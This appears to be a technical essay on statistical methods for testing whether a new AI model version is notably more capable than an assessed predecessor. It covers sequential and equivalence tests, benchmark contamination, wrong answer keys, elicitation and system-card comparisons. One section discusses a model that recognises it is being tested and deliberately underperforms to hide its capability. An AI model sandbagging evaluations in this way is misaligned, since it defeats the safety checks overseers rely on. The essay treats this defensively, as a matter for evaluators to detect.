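Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The usual remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each test must reach 0.5%. This raises the minimum detectable difference by about 30%, and the developer needs about 70% more items to offset it. When the developer is testing for significant gains, the correction suits a safety screen poorly, because it prevents needless assessments but makes missed jumps, which are worse, more likely.

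An equivalence test should limit the chance of clearing a version that is notably more capable. A developer that requires a version to pass on all ten benchmarks doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because a version with a notable jump on any one benchmark has at most a 5% chance of passing that one. However, an unchanged version may fail by chance. If it has a 91% chance of passing each benchmark, as with a standard error of 1.0 and a margin of three points, it passes all ten only 40% of the time. The correction is necessary when a single pass is enough for clearance. If a developer retests a version on fresh items up to ten times and stops at the first pass, a version exactly at the margin has a 40% chance of being cleared.

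Checking results as they arrive causes the same problem. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) tests whether an update changes a model's behavior outside limits that its developer declared. In simulations, the true rate of such changes was exactly 2%, the most the test tolerated. An analyst who recalculated an ordinary 95% upper confidence limit on this rate after every five samples, and stopped as soon as it was low enough to pass, would have wrongly certified 33% of these updates. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) reports that ordinary methods for ranking models had error rates of 3.3% and 3.6% when results were checked once, as planned, and failed only when results were checked repeatedly.

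A *sequential test* allows continuous monitoring without this inflation. One kind works like a series of bets. To exclude a three-point gain, the analyst starts with a stake of 1 and, after each item, multiplies it by

1 + 0.12 × (0.03 − d),

where d is +1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. The stake shrinks by about 12% in the first case, grows by about 12% in the second, and grows by 0.4% in the third. If the true gain is three points, the bets are fair, and if it is larger, they lose on average. By a theorem known as Ville's inequality, a stake in such a game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The analyst can therefore check after every item, stop when the stake reaches 20, and conclude that the gain is below three points, with at most a 5% risk of error.

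If the versions are equally good and disagree on a quarter of the items, this takes about 1,700 items on average, roughly the number the fixed test needs for 80% power. The 0.12 suits this case, but the analyst does not know the disagreement rate beforehand, so methods used in practice adjust the bet as results arrive and may take longer.

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) applies this idea to model updates. Its method classifies an update as improving accuracy by more than a set tolerance, worsening it by more than that, or changing it by less. To save human effort, another AI model first predicts which version is right on each item. The method uses these predictions to choose which items a person should check, and corrects its estimate for errors in the predictions. If the predictions are poor, the test takes longer,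 but the risk of a wrong decision stays below the chosen level.

The method was tested on four upgrades scored on MMLU-Pro, including Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. All four upgrades improved scores by between two and ten points. The method correctly classified these gains as improvements with a tolerance of two points and as negligible with a tolerance of ten, and it made no wrong decision in any run. Checking items at random without a judge took 5.4 times as many human labels on average. The saving is worthwhile when specialists must grade the answers, as with laboratory protocols, but not when a computer can score them. The result applies only to the pool of items in the test, so a developer drawing conclusions about a wider range of tasks must still allow for question noise.

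For a long series of updates, Zhou and colleagues suggest procedures that control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of positive findings that are wrong. If a positive finding means that an update made no notable jump, a 5% rate would allow about one in 20 of these findings to be wrong, which may be too many for dangerous capabilities.

A sequential test can also put the burden of proof on the wrong side, by assuming that any change is within the tolerance until the data show otherwise. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents such a test for regulators who want to know whether a deployed model still behaves like the version they certified. Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to zero and ran the test on models from which they had removed the safety training. It detected even the least altered models almost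 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, but missed the change about a fifth of the time. An alarm from this test is therefore strong evidence of change, but the lack of one does not show that the model is unchanged.

### The argument from an assessed predecessor

A developer that has excluded a notable jump usually wants to conclude that the new version is safe enough to release. The full argument has four premises:

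1. The risk from the old version was acceptable.
2. The new version is not notably more capable.
3. Nothing else has changed that would materially raise the risk.
4. A gain smaller than the margin cannot make an acceptable risk unacceptable.

If the developer is 95% sure of each premise, the chance that all four hold could be as low as 80%.

The judgement about the old version may have been wrong, and it also becomes less reliable over time. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold even with foreseeable improvements in prompting, tools and fine-tuning over the following months. A new version released near the end of that period relies on a judgement that leaves little room for further improvements. Under the European code, if a reference model later turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference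 or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. The code does not by itself require the developer to withdraw the new model in the meantime.

An equivalence test supports the claim only for the kinds of task it contains, and only if the developer tested both versions under comparable conditions. An average score can hide new abilities. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed copy scored exactly the same as the original, but in 128 of these the two differed on individual items. The European code limits this problem by applying the exemption to one risk at a time. For example, a model may count as similarly safe for cyberattacks and still need a full assessment for biological weapons.

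Risk depends on more than capability. The code's risk factors include a model's speed, number of users and access to tools, and how easily someone could remove its safeguards. A new version with the same scores as the old one could be much more dangerous if its developer published the weights, because anyone could then strip out the safety training.

Whether a small gain matters depends on how far the old version was below the threshold. An equivalence margin of three points is safe if the old version was five points below, but if it was only two points below, the new version could pass the equivalence test and still cross the threshold. Developers seldom know this distance well, and a paired comparison does not measure it. However precise the test, the argument is incomplete unless the developer can also show that the distance exceeds the margin.

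The argument is most convincing when the new model is clearly weaker than the reference. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, explains that the code's drafters had this case in mind. A company that trains large, medium and small models together can concentrate on showing that the largest is safe, and will have little more to do for the others if it gives them similar safeguards. For example, if the small model scores ten points lower than the largest, with a standard error of 1.5, the upper limit for its gain is −7.5 points. The developer needs no margin, and even a substantial error in the test would not reverse the result. An upgrade that scores slightly higher than its predecessor does not have this room for error.

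## Differences between versions that the same questions cannot cancel

A paired comparison cancels whatever affects both versions alike, such as the difficulty of a hard item. Anything that affects only one version stays in:

measured gain = true gain + (bias in the new score − bias in the old score) + chance error.

Pairing, extra items and repeated answers reduce only chance error, which makes any remaining bias more likely to be mistaken for a real difference. Suppose two equally capable versions score two points apart only because one had better tools. The developer would find a significant difference about 15% of the time with a standard error of 2.2 points, and 98% of the time with a standard error of 0.5. A bias in favor of the new version leads to needless assessments, while a bias against it can hide a jump, even when the developer uses an equivalence test.

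### Wrong answer keys

Many tests contain items whose official answer is wrong. If a share e of the official answers is wrong and both versions get no credit for those items, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − e. If 10% are wrong, a true gap of five points is measured as 4.5. Two equally good versions still get the same score.

On a multiple-choice test the gap shrinks a little more, because a version that makes a mistake sometimes picks the option that the key wrongly marks as right. If mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, the gap is multiplied by 1 − e × m/(m − 1), where e is the share of questions with a wrong key and m is the number of options. With 10% of the keys wrong, this factor is 0.87 for four options and 0.8 for true-or-false items. A developer running an equivalence test should multiply the test's margin by the same factor.

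*From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 medical questions that all twelve models in the study answered incorrectly. One refers to a figure that is missing from the dataset. In another, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the correct answer in the key is to check the pulse. Whether these questions are defective or just difficult, they add nothing to the score difference between any two of the models.

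Wrong answer keys do create a false gap if one version has learned the mistakes. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for mislabeled items in tests of reward models, which grade other models' answers. One leading reward model agreed with the suspect labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land considers this consistent with leaked test data or with training aimed at the benchmark. If a tenth of a test's keys were wrong, and the newer of two equally capable versions agreed with 78% of them and the older with 38%, the newer one would score four points higher.

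*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong in a standard collection of 400,000 scanned documents. The best reported model still scores 98.8%. If the test documents have the same error rate as the rest, this model must give the wrong label for at least 9% of them. It probably learned the errors from the training documents, which come from the same archive.

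Automatic code checkers can also accept wrong solutions, and they do so more often for some models than for others. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) used results from stricter tests on the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. These tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's accepted solutions, with a range of 10.8% to 23.2% across agents. Two agents at those extremes that both appeared to solve 80% of the tasks would really have solved about 71% and 61%.

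A developer can first have specialists check the discordant items, since only these contribute to the measured gap. The specialists should not know which version was marked correct on each item. They should also check a sample of the other items, because a wrong answer key can make the versions appear to agree when only one is right.

### Items that leaked into training data

A version trained on an item and its answer may reproduce the answer instead of working it out, a problem researchers call *contamination*. If both versions were trained on the item, much of the advantage cancels, but the newer version's training data usually run to a later date and so are more likely to include it.

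*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, stated rules that Terminal-Bench 4.0 checks in hidden tests but omits from its instructions far more often than its predecessor, K3, did. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale without specifying vocal ranges. When the researchers asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. While solving 63 tasks, K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules of this kind on nine, and K3 on one. An automatic judge identified these cases, so some may be mistaken. Recalling the rules could have raised K3.1 Pro's score by up to 14 points, and K3's by less than two.

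The same paper tested K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 89 programming tasks and on altered versions of them. K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The gap between the two models narrowed only from 8.0 to 5.5 points, a change that could be due to chance with 89 tasks. Familiarity with the original tasks, or extra difficulty in the altered ones, seems to have affected both models about equally.

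Other evidence suggests that contamination is often shared. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models on the original wording of test items and again on paraphrases. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which leading developers had published results with others on which they had not, and found no significant sign that the developers optimized for the first group.

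Comparing two versions takes more precision than ranking 47 models of very different ability. In Xiao and Cheng's results, the median model had no more contamination than a clean reference model, but the excess was 3.5 points at the 95th percentile and 16 points at the highest. An excess of 3.5 points in the new version alone would exceed a three-point margin. The models were also old, from the period of Llama 2 and Llama 3.

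To estimate how much leaks have contributed, a developer can compare the gain on items published before and after the new version's data cutoff, the date at which its training data end. The most useful earlier items are those published after the old version's cutoff, because only the new version can have seen them. For example:

| Items published | Old version | New version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
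| Between the two cutoffs | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| After both cutoffs | 46% | 52% | 6 points |

The old version was trained on neither group, so its four-point fall suggests that the later items are harder. The new version's score fell by ten points. The six-point difference is the estimated effect of leaks, and the gain on the later items, also six points, is the better measure of progress. But the estimate of the leak effect is imprecise. With 250 items in each group and the typical correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 3.2 points for each gain and 4.5 points for the difference between them.

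Such a pattern may also arise without leaks, because a new version may really know more about the period between the two cutoffs. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models did worse on medical cases published after their cutoffs than on the full set, which the paper attributes to outdated knowledge as well as contamination. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) ranked models on 208 forecasting questions and again on the 94 that were free of possible leaks. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.53, and Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth, though with 94 questions some of this change must be chance.

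Cutoff dates are also uncertain. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), the stated cutoffs of some leading models now reach June 2026, so only a few months of newer tasks exist. DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot state no cutoff in the sources the review examined. A stated cutoff often covers only pretraining. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) points out that later training may include newer material, so any test published before a model's release could have leaked into its training data. A developer knows what data it used, but an outsider should count only items published after the release.

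Paraphrased items avoid the problem with dates. A version that has memorized an item does better on the original wording than on a paraphrase, and the developer can subtract the old version's difference from the new version's:

leak = (new on original − new on paraphrase) − (old on original − old on paraphrase).

Subtracting the old version's difference matters because paraphrasing can change an item's difficulty. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Xiao and Cheng found that even uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. The method does not detect leaks of the paraphrases, so the developer should keep them private.

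*CleanScore* (2026) supports this design. In one experiment, fine-tuning made a model about nine points worse in general, but on items the model had not seen, the difference between its scores on public and fresh wording did not detectably change. The paper also warns against looking only at items a model newly gets right. The developer should group items by whether the model could have seen them, because a group chosen by its results will include many items the model got right by luck.

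A developer that finds leaked items has to decide how to score them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* marks them all as wrong, which lowers the average of Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base from 85.2 to 68.6 and moves it from first to last among four models. In a safety comparison, this rule could hide a jump, because the new version might have solved some of the leaked items even if it had never seen them. Dropping those items for both versions is fairer, as long as enough remain. On HumanEval, ERNIE reproduced 96% of the problems along with their reference solutions, so dropping them would leave only 4%.

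### Items chosen because an older model failed them

Test writers often keep only the items that current models get wrong, so that the test stays hard. If the old version was one of those models, this biases the comparison toward its successor, because the new version can only match or beat the old one on items that the old one failed.

The statistical name for part of this effect is *regression to the mean*. Some of the old version's failures were bad luck, so it would do better on a second attempt. Take two equally capable versions that each solve half of a large pool of items, with a correlation of 0.5 between their scores. If the test writer keeps only the items that the old version failed on one attempt, the expected scores depend on why the versions disagree:

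| Cause of disagreement | Old version, original answers | Old version, new attempt | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in answering | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Lasting differences between the versions | 0% | 0% | 25% |

The first row uses Wang's Beta model. Rerunning the old version removes the false gap if luck caused it. The gap remains if the old version has lasting weaknesses that its successor does not share, because the test writer has filled the test with questions that expose those weaknesses and left out questions that expose the successor's own.

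Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, measured this effect using stored results. BigCodeBench-Hard, a programming test, keeps tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models solve. When Li drew random panels of eight models, counting a model's own results in the selection lowered its score on the remaining tasks by 4.1 points. With 96 models on the panel, the reduction was 0.4 points. About a third of the reduction remained when Li scored the models on their answers to a different prompt format, which had not been used to select the tasks. Rerunning the old version therefore probably removes most, but not all, of the bias.

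A successor may inherit some of its predecessor's weaknesses. When half of Li's panel came from one line of models, other models in that line lost about 0.7 points even though they had not voted. This shared penalty cancels when models in the line are compared with each other, but it is much smaller than the penalty for voting.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of simple questions, also selected its items by their difficulty for models. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, got it wrong in four attempts. They then wrote variants of each question and kept those that at least one of seven models got wrong. A comparison of GPT-5.5 with a later OpenAI model on this test would therefore tend to favor the later one. Most of the published comparisons avoid this bias, because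 16 of the 18 models in the main results came out after the selection was complete.

Researchers have known about this problem since at least 2021, when *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* found no case in which a model rose in the rankings after its own pretrained base helped filter the items. A developer that wants hard items can choose them by how hard people find them, or by the results of a large panel of models that excludes both versions and their relatives. It should not keep removing the items that the old version solves, since this has the same effect as selecting its failures.

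Choosing the reference model by its score causes an error in the opposite direction. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) explains that the top model in a ranking is there partly because of favorable noise. A developer that picks the highest-scoring earlier model as its reference and reuses that score will therefore underestimate the new version's gain. Testing the reference again on new items solves this.

### Different tools, prompts and budgets

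Test settings can affect accuracy more than the change of version does. Programs that classify scanned documents usually need other software to read the text from the image. Larson and Leach found that changing only the text-reading software moved accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 points, while successive generations of LayoutLM, a widely used classifier, differed by 0.19 to 0.82 points.

Dong and colleagues examined 57 reports that seven developers published with their leading models. Only a third of the results for agent tasks used the same version of the same benchmark, with the same set of tasks and *harness*, as the developer's previous report. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it through a task. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of making programs faster, the GPT models ran in OpenAI's Codex and all the others in Claude Code, so the paper treats its scores as comparisons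 of model and harness together.

Giving both versions the same nominal setting does not ensure equal conditions. Kelly and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra at a high and a low level of reasoning effort. Their strictest measure is the share of question groups in which a model gets all four variants right on all four attempts:

| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Average reasoning tokens |
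|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 83.4% | 92.4% | 382 and 204 |
| Low | 80.9% | 74.3% | 65 and 14 |

At low effort, the newer model trailed by 6.6 points but used less than a quarter as many reasoning tokens. In an unpaired calculation, its nine-point lead at the highest effort is significant, but its deficit at low effort is not. A developer that tested only at low effort would have seen no sign of the improvement.

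Identical settings show what changed in the model, while the best settings for each version show what a skilled user can now get from it. A developer can separate the effects by testing both versions in both set-ups, as in this invented example:

| | Old set-up | New set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 40% | 46% |
| New version | 44% | 58% |

The new version gains 4 points in the old set-up and 12 in the new one. Prompts and tools refined for an old model may suit its successor badly, so the old set-up can hide much of an improvement. To decide whether an earlier safety assessment still holds, the developer should compare the new version's 58% with the 40% that the old version scored when specialists assessed it. Better elicitation accounts for 6 of the 18 points between them, and the old version could have gained those 6 too. This is why Anthropic's 2025 rule also called for a new assessment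 after six months of such improvements.

If the developer compares the versions at their best settings, it should search equally hard for both and choose the settings on items that are not used in the comparison. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that scores were consistently too high when researchers used the same data to pick the best configuration and to report its result. If ten prompts are equally good and each score has an independent chance error of one point, the highest of the ten scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average. A developer that tried ten prompts on the new version and one on the old would, on average, see a gain of that size even if the versions were equally capable.

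Published reports often leave out the information needed to check this. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, compared what eight developers reported about elicitation for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some of their methods, such as tools and repeated attempts, though OpenAI did not say which tests used which methods. The institute found no mention of elicitation for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. The European code requires methods that minimize under-elicitation and match what likely misusers could do.

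### Refusals and models that recognize tests

A model that refuses a dangerous request usually gets no credit for that item, even though it may be able to carry out the request. Suppose the old version can solve 40% of the items in a test but refuses 10% of them, and the new version can solve 50% but refuses 30%. If refusals are unrelated to difficulty, the scores are 36% and 35%. With a standard error of one point, the new version would pass an equivalence test, even though someone who got past its safeguards would find it ten points more capable than the old version.

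Refusals affect scores even on harmless tests. On the simple questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Fable 5.1 refused 1.9% of the time and Fable 5.2 only 0.6%. Fable 5.2 scored 24 points higher on the strict measure, but counting refusals as correct answers reduces its lead to 22 points. In *Accelerate Bench*, the provider's safety classifiers stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on three of 32 tasks. It scored 65.6% on the other 29, and counting the three stopped tasks as zero lowers its average to about 59%.

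Leaving out the refused items is a poor solution because they may be the most dangerous ones. A developer can instead calculate a lower and an upper limit by counting all the refused items first as failures and then as successes. In the invented example, the new version's score would be between 35% and 65%, too wide a range to rule out a jump. Testing "helpful-only" variants, which have not learned to refuse, gives a better answer if such variants exist for both versions. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic reported using them in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

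A version may also underperform because it recognizes that it is being tested. If a new version could solve 50% of the items but deliberately failed a fifth of those, it would score 40% and might look no better than its predecessor. Repeating the test would not reveal this if the model behaved the same way each time. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect a test, but they can also suspect one without mentioning it, so a low rate of such remarks is weak evidence that they did not suspect a test. Kimi K3.1 Pro's knowledge of hidden grading rules shows that a model can be familiar with a particular test, but not that it underperforms on purpose.

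The European code also requires evaluators to minimize deception by the model during testing. In a paired comparison, one warning sign is a new version that fails many items its predecessor reliably solved while improving on harder ones. This can have an innocent explanation, because ordinary updates also cause failures on some items that the previous version solved. The developer should still examine those items before treating a low total as proof of low capability.

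### Scores near the floor or the ceiling

Paired tests need discordant items, which are rare when both versions fail almost everything or solve almost everything. If the old version solves two of 100 items and the new one solves three, at most five items can be discordant. The exact form of McNemar's test needs at least six for a significant result, so these scores can't produce one. The same is true if the versions fail two and three items. The small standard error may still make the comparison look precise.

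On multiple-choice tests, guessing sets a higher floor. Li looked at the MMLU questions that remained in MMLU-Pro after filtering. The 31 models that scored below 40% on the full set scored between 24% and 27% on these questions, where guessing gives 25%. Discordant items are plentiful, since two models guessing among four options will differ in correctness on 37.5% of items, but almost all of these differences are due to luck.

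Dong and colleagues show why a stricter pass mark may not help. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests. If a model passes by beating the median human contestant, the ten best models are statistically tied. If it has to match the contest winner, the test can distinguish two groups among the ten, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 score zero on every contest. If a developer compared a new model with one of those, the stricter mark would have moved the older model's score from near the top of the scale to zero.

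Graded scores work better here. Dong and colleagues scored how well each program did, allowing scores above the human reference, and the same ten models separated into three groups. On one Terminal-Bench task, which is to make a program faster, three models passed on every run, but the median speed-up was 10.9-fold for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3-fold for the other two. However, only 18 of that benchmark's 89 tasks measure a quantity like this, and graded scores did not separate the leading models better on every benchmark.

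Reliability can also distinguish versions that have reached the ceiling. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have an estimated 100% chance of getting at least one answer right in 16 attempts at a group of questions, but the newer model is nine percentage points more likely to get all 16 right. When scores are near the floor, a developer can give partial credit or add easier items that lead up to the dangerous ones.

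### When the old version is no longer available

A paired comparison needs the old version's result on every item, and outsiders may lose access to that version. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select their questions, but Google then withdrew it and redirected requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the older model is missing from their main results.

After the redirection, anyone who tried to compare those two models would have been comparing Gemini 3.6 Flash with itself. The versions would have appeared equivalent to testers who did not notice the change, and a larger test would have made that conclusion look firmer. A provider can also change a model's settings or safety filters without changing its name.

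Developers can avoid most of these problems by keeping the weights of the last fully assessed model, along with the software, tools and settings used to test it. They should also save every answer so that a new grader can mark both versions the same way. Stored answers cannot show how the old version would do on new items or with better elicitation, so they do not replace the model.

An outsider can save the old version's answers to a fixed set of items while it is still available, and repeat those items before each comparison. Some answers will change by chance, but if the success rates shift by more than they usually do between runs of the same model, the service has probably changed. The outsider should then compare the new version with the saved answers, if the items and settings are the same.

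## How developers and evaluators tell a jump from ordinary progress

AI models improve all the time, so a new version that scores six points higher than its predecessor may reflect only ordinary progress. A *capability jump* is a rise between two versions that exceeds a stated margin, and an analyst can detect it with one paired comparison. *Acceleration* is progress across several versions that is faster than the earlier trend. Detecting it requires at least three versions, so that there are two gains to compare.

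A large gain between successive versions and faster progress over time can occur separately. If a developer waits a year between releases instead of six months, each version will show about twice the gain at the same pace of progress. If it releases twice as often and each version makes the usual gain, yearly progress doubles, but no pair of successive versions will exceed the margin for a jump.

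### The error in a change of pace

Suppose three versions come out six months apart and answer the same 500 items. The change of pace is the second gain minus the first:

(s₃ − s₂) − (s₂ − s₁) = s₃ − 2s₂ + s₁,

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the scores in order of release. The middle score belongs to both gains. If the second version was unlucky, its low score makes the first gain look too small and the second too large, so steady progress looks like acceleration.

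If all three versions have the same variance V on one item and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the change of pace (the second gain minus the first) is 6V(1 − ρ), three times the variance of a single gain. With scores near 60% and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 2.2 points for one gain and 3.8 points for the change. If a gain of four points were followed by a gain of eight, the difference between them would be only about one standard error.

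A longer series of versions gives a better estimate, but few tests can cover a long series, because early models fail almost every item on a hard test and late models solve almost every item on an easy one.

### How an index links models that share no test

A *capability index*, such as the one by Ho and colleagues, estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty on a common scale. Tests that have been run on several models make these estimates comparable.

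Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test and model B scores 73%. On a newer, harder test that nobody gives to A, B scores 27% and model C scores 50%. On the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues used, with a steepness of 1, B is one unit of ability above A and C is one unit above B, so C is two units above A even though the two models have no test in common.

This conclusion depends heavily on B. If B had scored 38% on the harder test through good luck, C would appear only half a unit above B, and the index would place C and every later model half a unit too low. This error would look like a slowdown when one test replaced the other, while bad luck for B would look like a jump. The error shrinks as more models take both tests.

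In practice, a computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, did this with individual questions from several mathematics benchmarks. It set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150, to make its results comparable with the group's broader Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

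It built a similar index from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual programming tasks on which some questions reward guessing and others have a maximum score below 100%. Before fitting the curve, it rescaled each score:

adjusted score = (score − guessing rate)/(maximum − guessing rate),

with negative values set to zero. If guessing earns 25% and the maximum is 95%, a score of 60% becomes 50%. Without this step, the index would treat lucky guesses as ability.

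An index removes the effect of item difficulty much as a paired comparison does, because each item is equally difficult for every model that answers it. It can't remove the effect of an advantage that only one model has, such as leaked answers or better tools.

### Testing for a change of slope

Once models' abilities are on one scale, an analyst can plot them against release dates and check whether the trend line bends. METR noticed in its original 2025 study of time horizons that they were growing at a different rate for models released from 2024 onwards. Before trying to explain this change, the post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* checks whether a line with a bend fits METR's data better than a straight one.

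The comparison needs a penalty, because a line that may bend always fits at least as well as one that may not. A common choice is the *Bayesian information criterion*, or BIC, which analysts calculate for each line as

n × ln(average squared error) + k × ln(n),

where n is the number of models on the plot and k the number of quantities the analyst estimated. The line with the lower total wins. A single bend adds two quantities, its date and the change of slope. With 20 models, the bend must reduce the average squared error by at least 26% to be worth including.

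Epoch AI used this criterion for one of its curves but judged all of them by how well they predicted models left out of the fit. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures. The curves were a straight line, a line with at most one bend, separate lines for reasoning models (which write out long chains of thought before they answer) and other models, and five curves that speed up over time. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early models, measured the curve's errors on later ones, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors up to six months ahead.

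The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fit the three measures best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast, so there was both a jump and an acceleration. Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, and the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

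On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. Developers had not concentrated their recent training on tasks like WeirdML's, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. But the data included only about a year of models from before the change, so a bend would be hard to detect. The three measures that sped up mostly involve mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can train on the results, so progress elsewhere may not have accelerated.

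The choice of models also matters. Many analysts plot only models that set a new record, so a developer that starts releasing small updates more often adds more points to the recent part of the curve. Epoch AI repeated its analysis with only major numbered releases, and again with a daily value interpolated between records, so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress. The main conclusions stayed the same.

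### How soon a change would show

A rough calculation shows how long an analyst would have to wait. Suppose the index has been rising by 15 points a year, a new model appears every two months, and models scatter around the trend by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a faster slope, the analyst needs approximately:

| New pace | Typical scatter | If there was no jump | If there may also have been a jump |
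|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the old | 2 points | 2 models, 4 months | 4 models, 8 months |
| 2 times the old | 4 points | 4 models, 8 months | 7 models, 14 months |
| 1.3 times the old | 2 points | 5 models, 10 months | 9 models, 18 months |

The waits in the last column are longer because a jump also puts new models above the old line, so the analyst must see the gap grow to identify acceleration. The real wait would be longer than the table shows, since the old slope is uncertain and analysts usually choose the date of the bend after looking at the plot.

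A developer can gather enough data sooner by including checkpoints and unreleased models. Several models from the same training run add less information than the same number from separate runs, because they share whatever made that run unusually good or bad.

### Errors that all time horizons share

METR's time horizons show why a trend can be more reliable than any point on it. METR originally treated the times skilled people take on the tasks as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, allowed for uncertainty in those times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*.

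Confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

An error of this kind multiplies all the horizons by about the same amount, so it hardly changes the number of doublings between models. If one model's horizon is one hour and a later model's is four hours, the horizon has doubled twice. If people really need 2.3 times as long, the horizons are 2.3 and 9.2 hours, which is still two doublings.

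If more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, the resulting error would not cancel out between models. These people's times would understate how long those tasks take an average professional. The best models' horizons depend most on hard tasks, so they would be too low by a larger factor than earlier models' horizons, and the trend would be too shallow. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

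These results concern errors in the task times. METR's comparisons between individual models are still imprecise because luck affects which tasks each model solves.

### What system cards report about predecessors

Developers publish most of their comparisons between versions in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. When Anthropic judged in August 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 was not notably more capable than Opus 4, it published these results among others:

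| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard software problems solved, of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Hacking challenges solved, of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Creative biology | 0.47 ± 0.09 | 0.48 ± 0.09 |
| Second virology task | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Speeding up a program for AI chips | 72.65-fold | 58.47-fold |
| Reinforcement learning task | 0.625 | 0.425 |

None of these tests could reliably detect a small difference. On the hacking test, a challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts. Even if Opus 4.1 solved two new challenges and lost none, which is the strongest case for a real improvement, the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.5. The software scores are averages over repeated attempts, which reduces noise. If there were ten attempts per problem, and the question noise left after pairing was half the answer noise, the paired standard error would be about 4 points, roughly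 the size of the gain. The test would then have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 11 points. A fourfold rise in effective compute produces a gain that large only where scores climb steeply with compute.

The results are more informative together than individually. The addendum gives 16 overall scores for both models in biology, software, AI research and hacking. Opus 4.1 did better on eight and worse on eight, whereas a large general improvement would probably have raised most of them. Anthropic described the lower scores as "within expected performance fluctuations", which seems reasonable.

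But outsiders can't test it properly, because the addendum contains no paired errors or item-level results. The addendum also doesn't convert the scores into effective compute, the measure Anthropic had used to set its margin.

In a later card, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the company's capability frontier beyond the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. With safeguards off, Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most cyber tests. Opus users would therefore see progress, but a safety team that had already assessed Mythos Preview would find nothing beyond what it had examined.

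When assessing Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic also looked at the trend in capabilities. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a page of outside notes on that model's system card, reports that Anthropic's capability index was rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before. Anthropic attributed the change to human research and concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that AI was not yet dramatically accelerating its work.

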